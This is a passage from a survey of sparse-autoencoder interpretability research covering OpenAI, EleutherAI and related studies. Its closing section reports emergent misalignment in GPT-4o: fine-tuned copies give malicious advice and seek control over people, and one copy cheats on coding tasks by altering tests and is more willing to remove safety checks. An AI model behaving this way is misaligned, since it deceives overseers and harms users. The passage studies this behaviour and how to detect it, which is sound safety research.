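L(n, 32) = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on n at all, and Gao and colleagues call it the irreducible loss. Putting in two dictionary sizes and two values of k gives:

| Active latents (k) | Total latents (n) | Reducible error | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
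| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At k = 32, using 128 times as many latents lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Halving the reducible part of the error takes about 70 times as many latents. Extra latents help more at k = 128 because γ is negative, which makes the error fall faster with n when more latents are active. The formula applies only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

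The figures for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations. The 0.30 is the formula's prediction for a fully trained autoencoder of that size with 32 active latents. OpenAI's team did not have enough compute to finish training the 16-million-latent autoencoder, and they left it out of the series of fully trained ones. The number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so 128 times as many latents would need about 23 times as many tokens.

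The team fitted a second formula for the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, without waiting for training to finish:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

Here C is the compute used for the autoencoder as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute. When C is one hundred-thousandth, the formula gives an error of about 0.24. Gao and colleagues considered this formula less meaningful for autoencoders, because they wanted good latents and a bigger dictionary can lower the error without improving the latents.

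OpenAI also compared language models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. At a fixed k, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added.

### What the irreducible error might be

For the largest dictionary at k = 32, two-thirds of the predicted error is irreducible. This surprised the researchers because a large enough autoencoder could in principle reconstruct every vector exactly, whereas no language model can predict text perfectly, however large it is. But the formula fitted much worse without a term for irreducible error.

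The researchers' best guess was that some parts of the activations have much less structure than others. To study the least structured case, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise. The error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for real activations from GPT-2 small. Error that falls this slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant, so some of the "irreducible" error may be shrinking too slowly to detect at the sizes anyone has trained.

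Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error directly in published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, which suggests that the autoencoders mostly miss certain directions altogether. This part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 even as the dictionaries grew more than tenfold.

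Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on the nonlinear error and got poor reconstructions and latents that were harder to interpret. This suggests that the error isn't made of rare features that a larger dictionary would capture. It also doesn't seem to be noise with no effect on the model, because leaving it out made the model's predictions worse in proportion to its size.

Another possibility is that some of what a model represents is curved. For example, researchers have found language models that represent cyclic concepts as points on a circle. A sum of a few fixed directions covers a flat region, so it can only approximate a curve. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 artificial datasets, varying curvature and number of dimensions separately. The number of dimensions most influenced how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew,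 while curvature most influenced how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. Autoencoders reconstructed the flat datasets almost perfectly.

The evidence from real models is more limited. Zaher and colleagues studied every layer of two Gemma 2 models, but only six had autoencoders in enough sizes to estimate an irreducible error. In each model, the layers with more curvature and more dimensions did have higher estimates. OpenAI fitted its formula at only one layer of GPT-4, so its coefficients may not hold at other layers.

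Curved features could also make the number of latents misleading. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that dozens of latents could each cover a small arc and slightly lower the loss. A large dictionary might use most of its latents on a few common curved features and never learn the rare ones. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

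Michaud and colleagues could not say whether real autoencoders behave this way. When they let the points' distance from the centre vary, which may be more realistic, extra latents soon stopped helping. But their result is a good reason not to treat the GPT-4 autoencoder's 16 million latents as 16 million separate concepts.

### 98.2% of the loss, or 10% of the compute

An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error and still lose information that the language model uses to predict text. In some layers of GPT-2 small, for example, the autoencoder has an unusually low normalised error on the first token of a passage, but putting that reconstruction back into the model harms its predictions more than doing so at other positions. Gao and colleagues therefore used four further measures of quality. The first, downstream loss, measures how well the language model predicts text when it runs on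 the reconstruction.

Researchers usually report this as the share of loss recovered, a measure Anthropic had used for its one-layer model. OpenAI's autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss for GPT-4.

This figure is measured against a very generous baseline. Setting the whole residual stream to zero ruins the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose a hypothetical model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when the residual stream is zeroed. An autoencoder that recovers 98.2% would leave the loss at 2.18. An increase of that size would be serious for a large model, because lowering the loss by even a small amount takes a great deal of extra compute.

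Gao and colleagues preferred to report the loss as the amount of compute needed to train a language model with that same loss. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This shows that the part of the activations the autoencoder fails to reconstruct matters a great deal to GPT-4's performance. It doesn't mean that the autoencoder found 10% of GPT-4's features, or that the altered model would behave like a smaller one in every respect.

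Some of that loss may be easy to recover. An autoencoder trained only to minimise squared error treats all errors of the same size alike, even though some affect the model's output much more than others. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final stage of training that also penalised changes to the model's predictions. On two much smaller language models, this removed 20–50% of the extra loss. Several other quick fixes gave similar gains, but combining them added little, so they probably all corrected the same problem. Results on other tests were mixed.

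The share of loss recovered against zeroed activations is still a common measure, though it makes autoencoders look better than they are. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes it. The paper also warns that small improvements in sparsity and reconstruction do not necessarily make an autoencoder more useful for interpretability.

### Probes, explanations and ablations

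The other measures apply to individual latents. One tests whether the autoencoder has found features researchers would expect. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text is in French, whether a product review is positive and whether a person is a politician. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent separately and recorded the best result.

On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally did better, and TopK usually beat ReLU. The 16-million-latent autoencoder started to develop latents that did well on these tasks after about 10 billion tokens, although it was trained without labels. The test takes little compute, but it was noisy, and it depends on the researchers correctly guessing which features a model would have.

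The third measure is whether a simple explanation predicts when a latent is active. A good explanation needs high recall, meaning it covers most of the cases where the latent is active, and high precision, meaning the latent is active in most of the cases it covers. OpenAI researchers had earlier found a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well on their automated test because it covered all of those cases, even though it also covered many where the unit was inactive. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to worsen as dictionaries grew and their latents became more specific.

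Checking precision with GPT-4 as the explainer would have been too expensive, so the team used a much simpler program called Neuron to Graph. It starts with a passage that activates a latent and cuts tokens from the beginning until it has the shortest ending that still activates the latent. It then checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace without stopping the activation, and treats those as wildcards. The result is a set of short text patterns.

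These patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one latent in the paper, and 0.06 and 0.05 for another. In GPT-2 small, explanations for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision.

The team then combined this test with downstream loss. They replaced every latent's real value with the value its text patterns predicted, rebuilt the activations and ran GPT-2 small on the result. At best, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone. These simple explanations had some success, but they left most of what the autoencoder had captured unexplained.

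The last measure, ablation sparsity, is about a latent's effects. The researchers expected that removing a natural feature should change the model's predictions for only a few tokens. They switched off one latent at a time, recorded the change in the score of every possible token at 16 positions, and computed

(sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes)

This measure equals m when m scores change by the same amount and the others stay the same, so it works as an effective count of the scores affected. In GPT-2 small, switching off a latent affected 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so even 10% of the scores across 16 positions is around 80,000.

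All of these measures generally improved with more total latents, but increasing k, the number of active latents, had mixed effects. It made the text explanations worse, but it improved the probe results up to a point and narrowed the effects of removing a latent. At k = 512, close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, many latents were active much of the time, and both the probe and ablation results got worse.

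The team reported the text-pattern and ablation results only for GPT-2 small. For the GPT-4 autoencoder, the published evidence comes mainly from downstream loss, the probe tasks and examples of text that activates its latents.

### What the latents look like and what OpenAI could not interpret

Some GPT-4 latents are easy to recognise. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) shows one for flawed things, especially people, which is active on passages about difficult toddlers, badly designed software and corrupt churches. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* mentions others for price increases and for rings in abstract algebra. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's latents tended to be more complex than GPT-2's, and that some were active on the same concept in several languages.

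The team also looked for latents related to safety. They wrote a prompt, chose continuations to compare, and calculated which latents contributed most to the difference. Using this method on a 131,072-latent autoencoder for GPT-2 small, they quickly found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. Holding the profanity latent at a negative value made the model swear much less, though it sometimes still copied swear words from the prompt. The paper does not report a similar steering experiment on GPT-4.

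OpenAI reported that many of the GPT-4 latents were hard to interpret. Some had no clear pattern, and others often activated on text unrelated to their apparent concept. Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough. They hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries might solve this. They also thought that 64-token passages might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

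OpenAI added that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. Even a perfect dictionary for one layer would not explain how the model computes its features or what later layers do with them.

OpenAI estimated that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might need billions or even trillions of latents, which would be difficult even with its improved methods. The team's formula suggests that size alone might not be enough. At k = 32, it gives an error of about 0.25 for a billion latents and 0.22 for a trillion, nearly all of it irreducible. The exact numbers are unreliable because these sizes are far beyond anything the team trained, but if the irreducible error is real, adding latents will not remove it.

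OpenAI hoped that the latents it had found could help with monitoring and steering, and said it planned to test this in its most advanced models.

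## EleutherAI's open tools and experiments

In September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic published its one-layer results, a small group connected with EleutherAI reported interpretable latents in two open language models. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. Gao was later the first author of OpenAI's paper on the GPT-4 autoencoder. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. One of its stated goals is to ensure that the ability to study large models is not limited to a handful of companies.

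### Interpretable latents in the Pythia models

Five researchers produced *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), with EleutherAI acting more as a host than as an employer. The three lead authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, two of them alongside another organisation. Robert Huben listed no affiliation, and Lee Sharkey, whose earlier experiments with autoencoders prompted the work, was at Apollo Research. EleutherAI had trained the Pythia language models that the group studied, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied processors through EleutherAI. Outside grants and a mentoring programme at least partly supported the lead authors and Huben.

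The group trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 512 dimensions, and Pythia-410M. They used an L1 penalty and made the encoder the transpose of the decoder. Each run used 5 to 50 million activation vectors, compared with Anthropic's 8 billion, and took less than an hour on a single processor.

GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each latent based on five passages that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on ten other passages, half of them highly activating and half random. The latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity. On average, the latents scored higher than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and the directions found by independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values least resemble random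 noise. This advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder offered almost no improvement.

Many individual labels were still poor. Among the first five latents in layer 1, the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, but "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its predictions were slightly misleading.

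### Swapping Bob for Vanessa

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents could pinpoint the information behind one particular behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob", the indirect object. The researchers ran the model on a second version of the sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place and recorded the latents' values at one layer. Then they ran the original sentence and moved a chosen set of latents, F, to the recorded values:

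x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ, summed over the latents j in F

Here cⱼ is the value of latent j on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its value on the altered one, and fⱼ is its direction. If the latents in F encode the name, the model's predictions should now match those for the sentence about Vanessa. The researchers measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. An algorithm ranked the latents so that changing each additional one usually narrowed the average gap over 50 test cases.

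At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, narrowing the gap to a given level took fewer and smaller changes with latents than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity separated the name from the other information in the vector.

The sparser dictionaries also stopped further from the target. The formula changes only what the dictionary represents and leaves the reconstruction error as it was for Bob, including any information about the name it contains. A full set of principal components has no reconstruction error, so it can reach the target exactly.

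The reconstruction error was large enough that replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. The model became roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The method also worked less well on feed-forward blocks, where many latents died. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to label.

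### Sparsify, which stores nothing

*Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes Sparsify, a library EleutherAI later built for training autoencoders on much larger open models. The user chooses a language model, a collection of text and one or more points inside the model. For each batch of text, Sparsify runs the model, uses the activation vectors at those points to update the autoencoders, and then discards the vectors. Most other libraries, such as SAELens, store the activations on disk.

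Meta's Llama 3 8B shows how much storage this saves. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the vectors for 8 billion tokens would take up about 65 terabytes for one layer and about 2 petabytes for all 32. Sparsify can also train autoencoders for many layers in a single pass through the text. One of EleutherAI's example commands trains one for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

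The drawback of Sparsify is that every new run has to recompute the activations. Trying ten settings one after another takes ten passes through the language model, whereas with stored activations it takes one. Sparsify is therefore better suited to researchers applying a settled training recipe to a big model than to those still working out the recipe.

The library uses OpenAI's TopK rule by default. EleutherAI declined to support the L1 penalty because it believed TopK was at least as good in every respect. It later found an exception in its own experiments, where TopK autoencoders depended more on their random starting weights.

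### From a numbered latent to a scored explanation

Labelling a million latents by hand is impractical, so EleutherAI released an automated pipeline for the job in July 2024. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released it as Delphi, a library that works in three steps.

EleutherAI's pipeline first runs the language model and its autoencoder over a large sample of text and saves which latents fire, where and how strongly. EleutherAI recommends using at least 10 million tokens. The saved data takes up a manageable amount of storage because the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues studied had fewer than 60 active latents per token. But many latents rarely or never fire, even over 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the latents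 in each layer never fired on the sample, and another 15% fired no more than 200 times.

Next, the language model Llama 3.1 70B writes the explanation. It receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and describes in a phrase what they have in common. Because the passages are so short, the method will probably do badly on latents that track something over several paragraphs.

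Finally, a language model receives the explanation and tries to work out from it when the latent is active. Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of doing this:

- In simulation, the older method from OpenAI, the scorer predicts the latent's strength at every token.
- In detection, it reads whole passages and judges which ones activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.

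These scoring methods can disagree sharply about the same explanation. The explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It picked out the right kind of word, such as "is", but was too vague about the context. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it was easy to recognise a marked web address but hard to tell which part of it activated the latent.

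### What a million labels cost

EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Nearly all the saving comes from scoring. Testing an explanation on five examples took a prompt of about 24,000 tokens with simulation, but fewer than 800 with detection or fuzzing.

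Five examples is a light test, however. Paulo and colleagues later estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 examples each:

| Method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At these prices, scoring 1.5 million latents with both detection and fuzzing would cost about $19,000 with Llama, far less than simulation but well above the headline figure of $1,300.

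### How far to trust the scores

Fuzzing and detection are cheaper than simulation and do not seem to be worse. When people rated 81 explanations against passages of text, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Explanations written by Llama 70B, Claude and a human received similar fuzzing and detection scores.

On Gemma 2 9B, the larger dictionary had a median fuzzing score of 0.76. Neurons scored 0.62, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active on each token. Random explanations scored 0.51, and explanations for an autoencoder with random weights scored 0.55. The trained latents are therefore easier to explain than neurons, but 0.76 is still far from perfect, since guessing scores about 0.5.

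The choice of examples also affects the explanation, as the critic of Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge label had argued. One latent's strongest examples suggested that it represented the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from its whole activation range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and an explanation that covered them raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95. But sampling the whole range can also make an explanation worse. Another latent's strongest examples led to a good explanation about food and leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89, while examples from its whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

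An explanation can pass detection without distinguishing its latent from similar latents, and testing on more examples of the same kind won't fix this. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage on which a latent is inactive usually has nothing in common with the passages that activate it. When EleutherAI asked a language model to write new passages that fitted each explanation, for a significant fraction of explanations none of the passages activated the latent. The first version of fuzzing also failed badly at spotting wrongly marked examples.

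Later researchers have changed how the explanations are written. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a structured language that is as accurate and gives shorter, more consistent descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an AI agent to propose rival explanations and test them on specially written prompts. This produced better explanations than a single attempt and deals more directly with the problem of near misses.

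Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. EleutherAI found one in a Pythia model that fired on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but made words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. Paulo and colleagues therefore added intervention scoring. They strengthen a latent while the model generates a few tokens, then measure whether a scoring model finds the explanation more plausible given the new text than given ordinary text. When comparing latents, they keep the size of the effect on the model's predictions fixed, because strengthening any latent enough makes the model repeat itself and makes the latent easy to explain. Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a bad label may only mean that someone tried to explain what activates the latent instead of how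 it affects the output.

### Same data, different latents

A good label shows that a latent is understandable, but another training run might produce different latents that are just as understandable. At EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

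The latents are in arbitrary order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other in the way that maximized average similarity. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. This threshold is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is not very strict in a space of 768 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

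Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia model. On average, about 35% of the latents in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would have been unmatched. Evidently, some latents recur in almost every run while many others rarely do. The latents that recurred in every run tended to fire often.

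The unshared latents had lower detection scores on average, but some had very good explanations. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language and scored 0.91. The closest latent in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.27. Anyone who had trained only that other autoencoder would have missed the legal latent.

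Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while activating more latents per token reduced it. Enlarging the dictionary, which OpenAI had hoped would make latents cleaner, also made them less likely to recur from one run to the next.

### Whether there is one true list

Elhage and colleagues had hoped to list every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose's result means that no single dictionary can serve as that list. It also means that failing to find a latent for deception in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no such feature, because a dictionary trained with a different random seed might contain one.

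The result doesn't rule out a list of features, since a model might have a very long one and each run might recover a different part. The autoencoder's loss function has many local minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. But a short list is hard to reconcile with so many latents having no counterpart in eight further runs. Curved features could also explain the mismatch, since two runs could cover the same circle with differently placed arcs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing the activation space into categories, which can be divided further. Cunningham and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2023. As they raised the sparsity penalty, reconstruction worsened smoothly, with no obvious right number of active latents.

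The best counter-evidence comes from autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. Earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries, found that more than 90% of latents on GPT-2 were shared between seeds, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that L1 autoencoders share more latents across seeds than TopK ones do. Anthropic's one-layer experiment also found similar latents in two separately trained models, though it compared the latents' activity rather than their directions and did not require one-to-one pairs.

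Different runs can agree and still be wrong. If the L1 penalty favours combined latents such as "the in physics", it will favour them under every seed, so each run will repeat the mistake. Stability is probably best treated as necessary but not sufficient for a true list of features.

### Transcoders, and the neurons inside them

EleutherAI's researchers also questioned whether autoencoders were the right models to train. An autoencoder trained on a feed-forward block's output describes that output, but not how the block computed it from its input. A transcoder has the same sparse hidden layer but learns to predict the block's output from its input. Each latent then connects a pattern in the block's input to a direction in its output.

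In early 2025 the EleutherAI team trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders on the same model and data, then used the automated pipeline to score how interpretable their latents were. The transcoders' latents scored significantly higher. This might be partly because a transcoder's encoder takes its input from the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues had already found that autoencoders trained on the residual stream score slightly better than those trained on feed-forward outputs.

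The team also proposed a skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec z + W_skip x + b

Suppose a block halves every input and also adds a fixed vector whenever it detects a certain phrase. An ordinary transcoder has to use latents to reproduce the halving at every token. A skip transcoder adds a linear path, W_skip, which can do the halving and leave the latents free to represent the phrase. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones, and their latents were just as interpretable. But the linear path is not sparse, so whatever passes through it gets no label.

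Transcoders can also be used to trace how latents in different layers influence one another on a given prompt. According to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, EleutherAI released its own library for this, called Attribute.

The most serious challenge to the transcoder results came in October 2026 from Stepan Shabalin, who had worked on them and was by then in Anthropic's fellowship programme. He led a study with Mateusz Piotrowski of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many latents were close copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to nearly the same directions. In the later layers, these copies typically made up around half or more of all latent activity.

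This helps explain the seed result. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different seeds, more than 90% of the neuron copies reappeared in both the smallest and largest dictionaries. Neurons are fixed parts of the language model, so every run can find the same ones. Among all latents, the share that reappeared fell from 30% in the smallest dictionary (about 9,800 of 32,000) to 2% in the largest (about 22,000 of a million).

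Shabalin and Piotrowski concluded that only the neuron copies correspond stably to anything in the block. Their figures suggest that this is too strong for large dictionaries. Neuron copies made up 78% of the repeatable latents in the smallest dictionary but only 48% in the largest, so about half of those in the largest were something else.

EleutherAI's researchers also tried using the neurons directly, keeping only the most active ones on each token and training a single linear map to correct the result. The language model's predictions stayed closer to its original predictions than with a transcoder, even though the reconstruction error was much higher. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct evidently has little effect on what the model does.

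Neurons were much worse than transcoder latents at representing very specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the best latent and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The example that most strongly activated the latent contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their highest activations, but considerably harder across their full range of activations. A transcoder therefore still gives cleaner and more specific labels, though the neurons may be a better guide to what the model computes.

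### EleutherAI's work in 2026

By late 2026 EleutherAI's interpretability team was working on a wider range of subjects. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists the team's members as Nora Belrose, David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo, and its subjects as interpretability methods, training dynamics, data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it), open-weight safety and behavioural safety. EleutherAI's summary of its current work covers safeguards that survive fine-tuning of open models, and studies of deception and sycophancy, but does not mention sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI still distributes Sparsify and Delphi through PyPI, the public index of Python software, alongside Bergson, its newer library for data attribution.

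## OpenAI after 2024: explaining misaligned behaviour and training sparse models

OpenAI published its GPT-4 autoencoder with little evidence that the latents could help with safety. A year later, it used a smaller autoencoder, with 2.1 million latents, to investigate a failure in GPT-4o, which can start to behave badly in general after being trained on one narrow fault.

Betley and colleagues had reported this failure earlier in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code paired with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that insecure code was only one of many ways to cause it, and used the autoencoder to investigate why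 it happens. They presented the work at ICLR 2026.

### How a narrow fault spreads

The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 open-ended prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

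Fine-tuning on every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. In one example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o suggested freelancing and selling valuables. A copy fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

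Wang and colleagues produced the same effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning, in which a grader only scores each answer. Scores carry far less information than thousands of written answers, so the team suspected that the training drew on something the model already represented. The model's written reasoning also suggested this, since after training that rewarded wrong answers, it sometimes described itself as "AntiGPT" or as having a "bad boy" persona.

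### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The researchers compared GPT-4o's latents before and after fine-tuning to find out what had changed inside the model, an approach known as model diffing. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training, because they expected the relevant concepts to form at that stage. The autoencoder used the TopK rule with 64 active latents. They trained it on 136 billion tokens in passages of 1,024 tokens, 16 times as long as those for the GPT-4 autoencoder.

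For each latent i, the researchers ran both versions of the model on the 44 test prompts and computed

Δᵢ = (average value after fine-tuning) − (average value before)

They averaged each latent's increase over nine misaligned models and ranked the latents by that average. A latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

Fine-tuning changes many things at once, so a large increase doesn't show that a latent causes the bad behaviour. To test for causation, the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents. They took the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tested each at 15 strengths, and chose the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They then kept the ten latents with the strongest effect, and also tried subtracting them from the misaligned models.

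Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment, although the activity of nine others had risen more, and #573 was also among the final ten. The size of the increase helped narrow 2.1 million latents to a thousand, but it poorly predicted which of those most affected misalignment.

### The toxic persona

Latent #10 responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime pilot laughing about firing on crowds. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested it on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary requests. A prompt that told the model to play a character without rules activated the latent more strongly than an ordinary request in about 96% of random pairings, and more strongly than a jailbreak that used other tricks in 93%. This is why the researchers called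 it a persona latent rather than just "toxic language".

When OpenAI researchers added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o, the model produced responses like those of a comically evil character. When a prompt offered it one wish, the response was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models reduced the behaviour by different amounts. According to OpenAI, it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

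Most of the other strong latents concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for sarcastic characters in fiction. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it state more falsehoods, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire made its answers less accurate. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and their latent for sarcasm in fiction was more active.

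Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many personas from its original training text, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen those personas because they make bad advice more likely, but they also bring other bad behaviour. The team tested part of this by steering the original model with latent #10 and measuring how well it predicted the fine-tuning answers. Its loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every correct set. Strengthening this direction is therefore one way for training on incorrect advice to lower the loss, even though the direction has nothing to do with cars or health. The experiment doesn't show that training works this way, and Wang and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear.

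Steering can make a model's answers less coherent. Some steered answers made no sense or ended abruptly, and OpenAI compared adding a single vector to using a "blunt instrument". The 10% limit means that up to one in ten answers from the models behind the reported effects may have been incoherent.

### Detecting misalignment early

The change in latent #10 perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones across the synthetic datasets. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had picked the latent using nine of the misaligned models. A more demanding test used mixtures of good and bad training data:

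| Training data | Share of bad answers at which latent #10 rose substantially | Share at which misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% | 75% |
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |

With 5% bad answers, or about 300 in a set of 6,000, the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Someone monitoring the latent could have noticed the problem before the model gave any misaligned answers on that test.

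Latent #10 also became more active in a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by altering the tests that check the code. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test too, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The team repeated the model diffing on this copy and found a latent for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. Strengthening either one made GPT-4o behave worse.

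After a few steps of training on human-written answers, including good ones, GPT-4o became incoherent and somewhat misaligned. Latent #10 was not very active in those models, so a monitor that tracked only this latent would not have flagged them. Wang and colleagues think this misalignment was a different phenomenon, because it almost disappeared once they excluded the more incoherent models.

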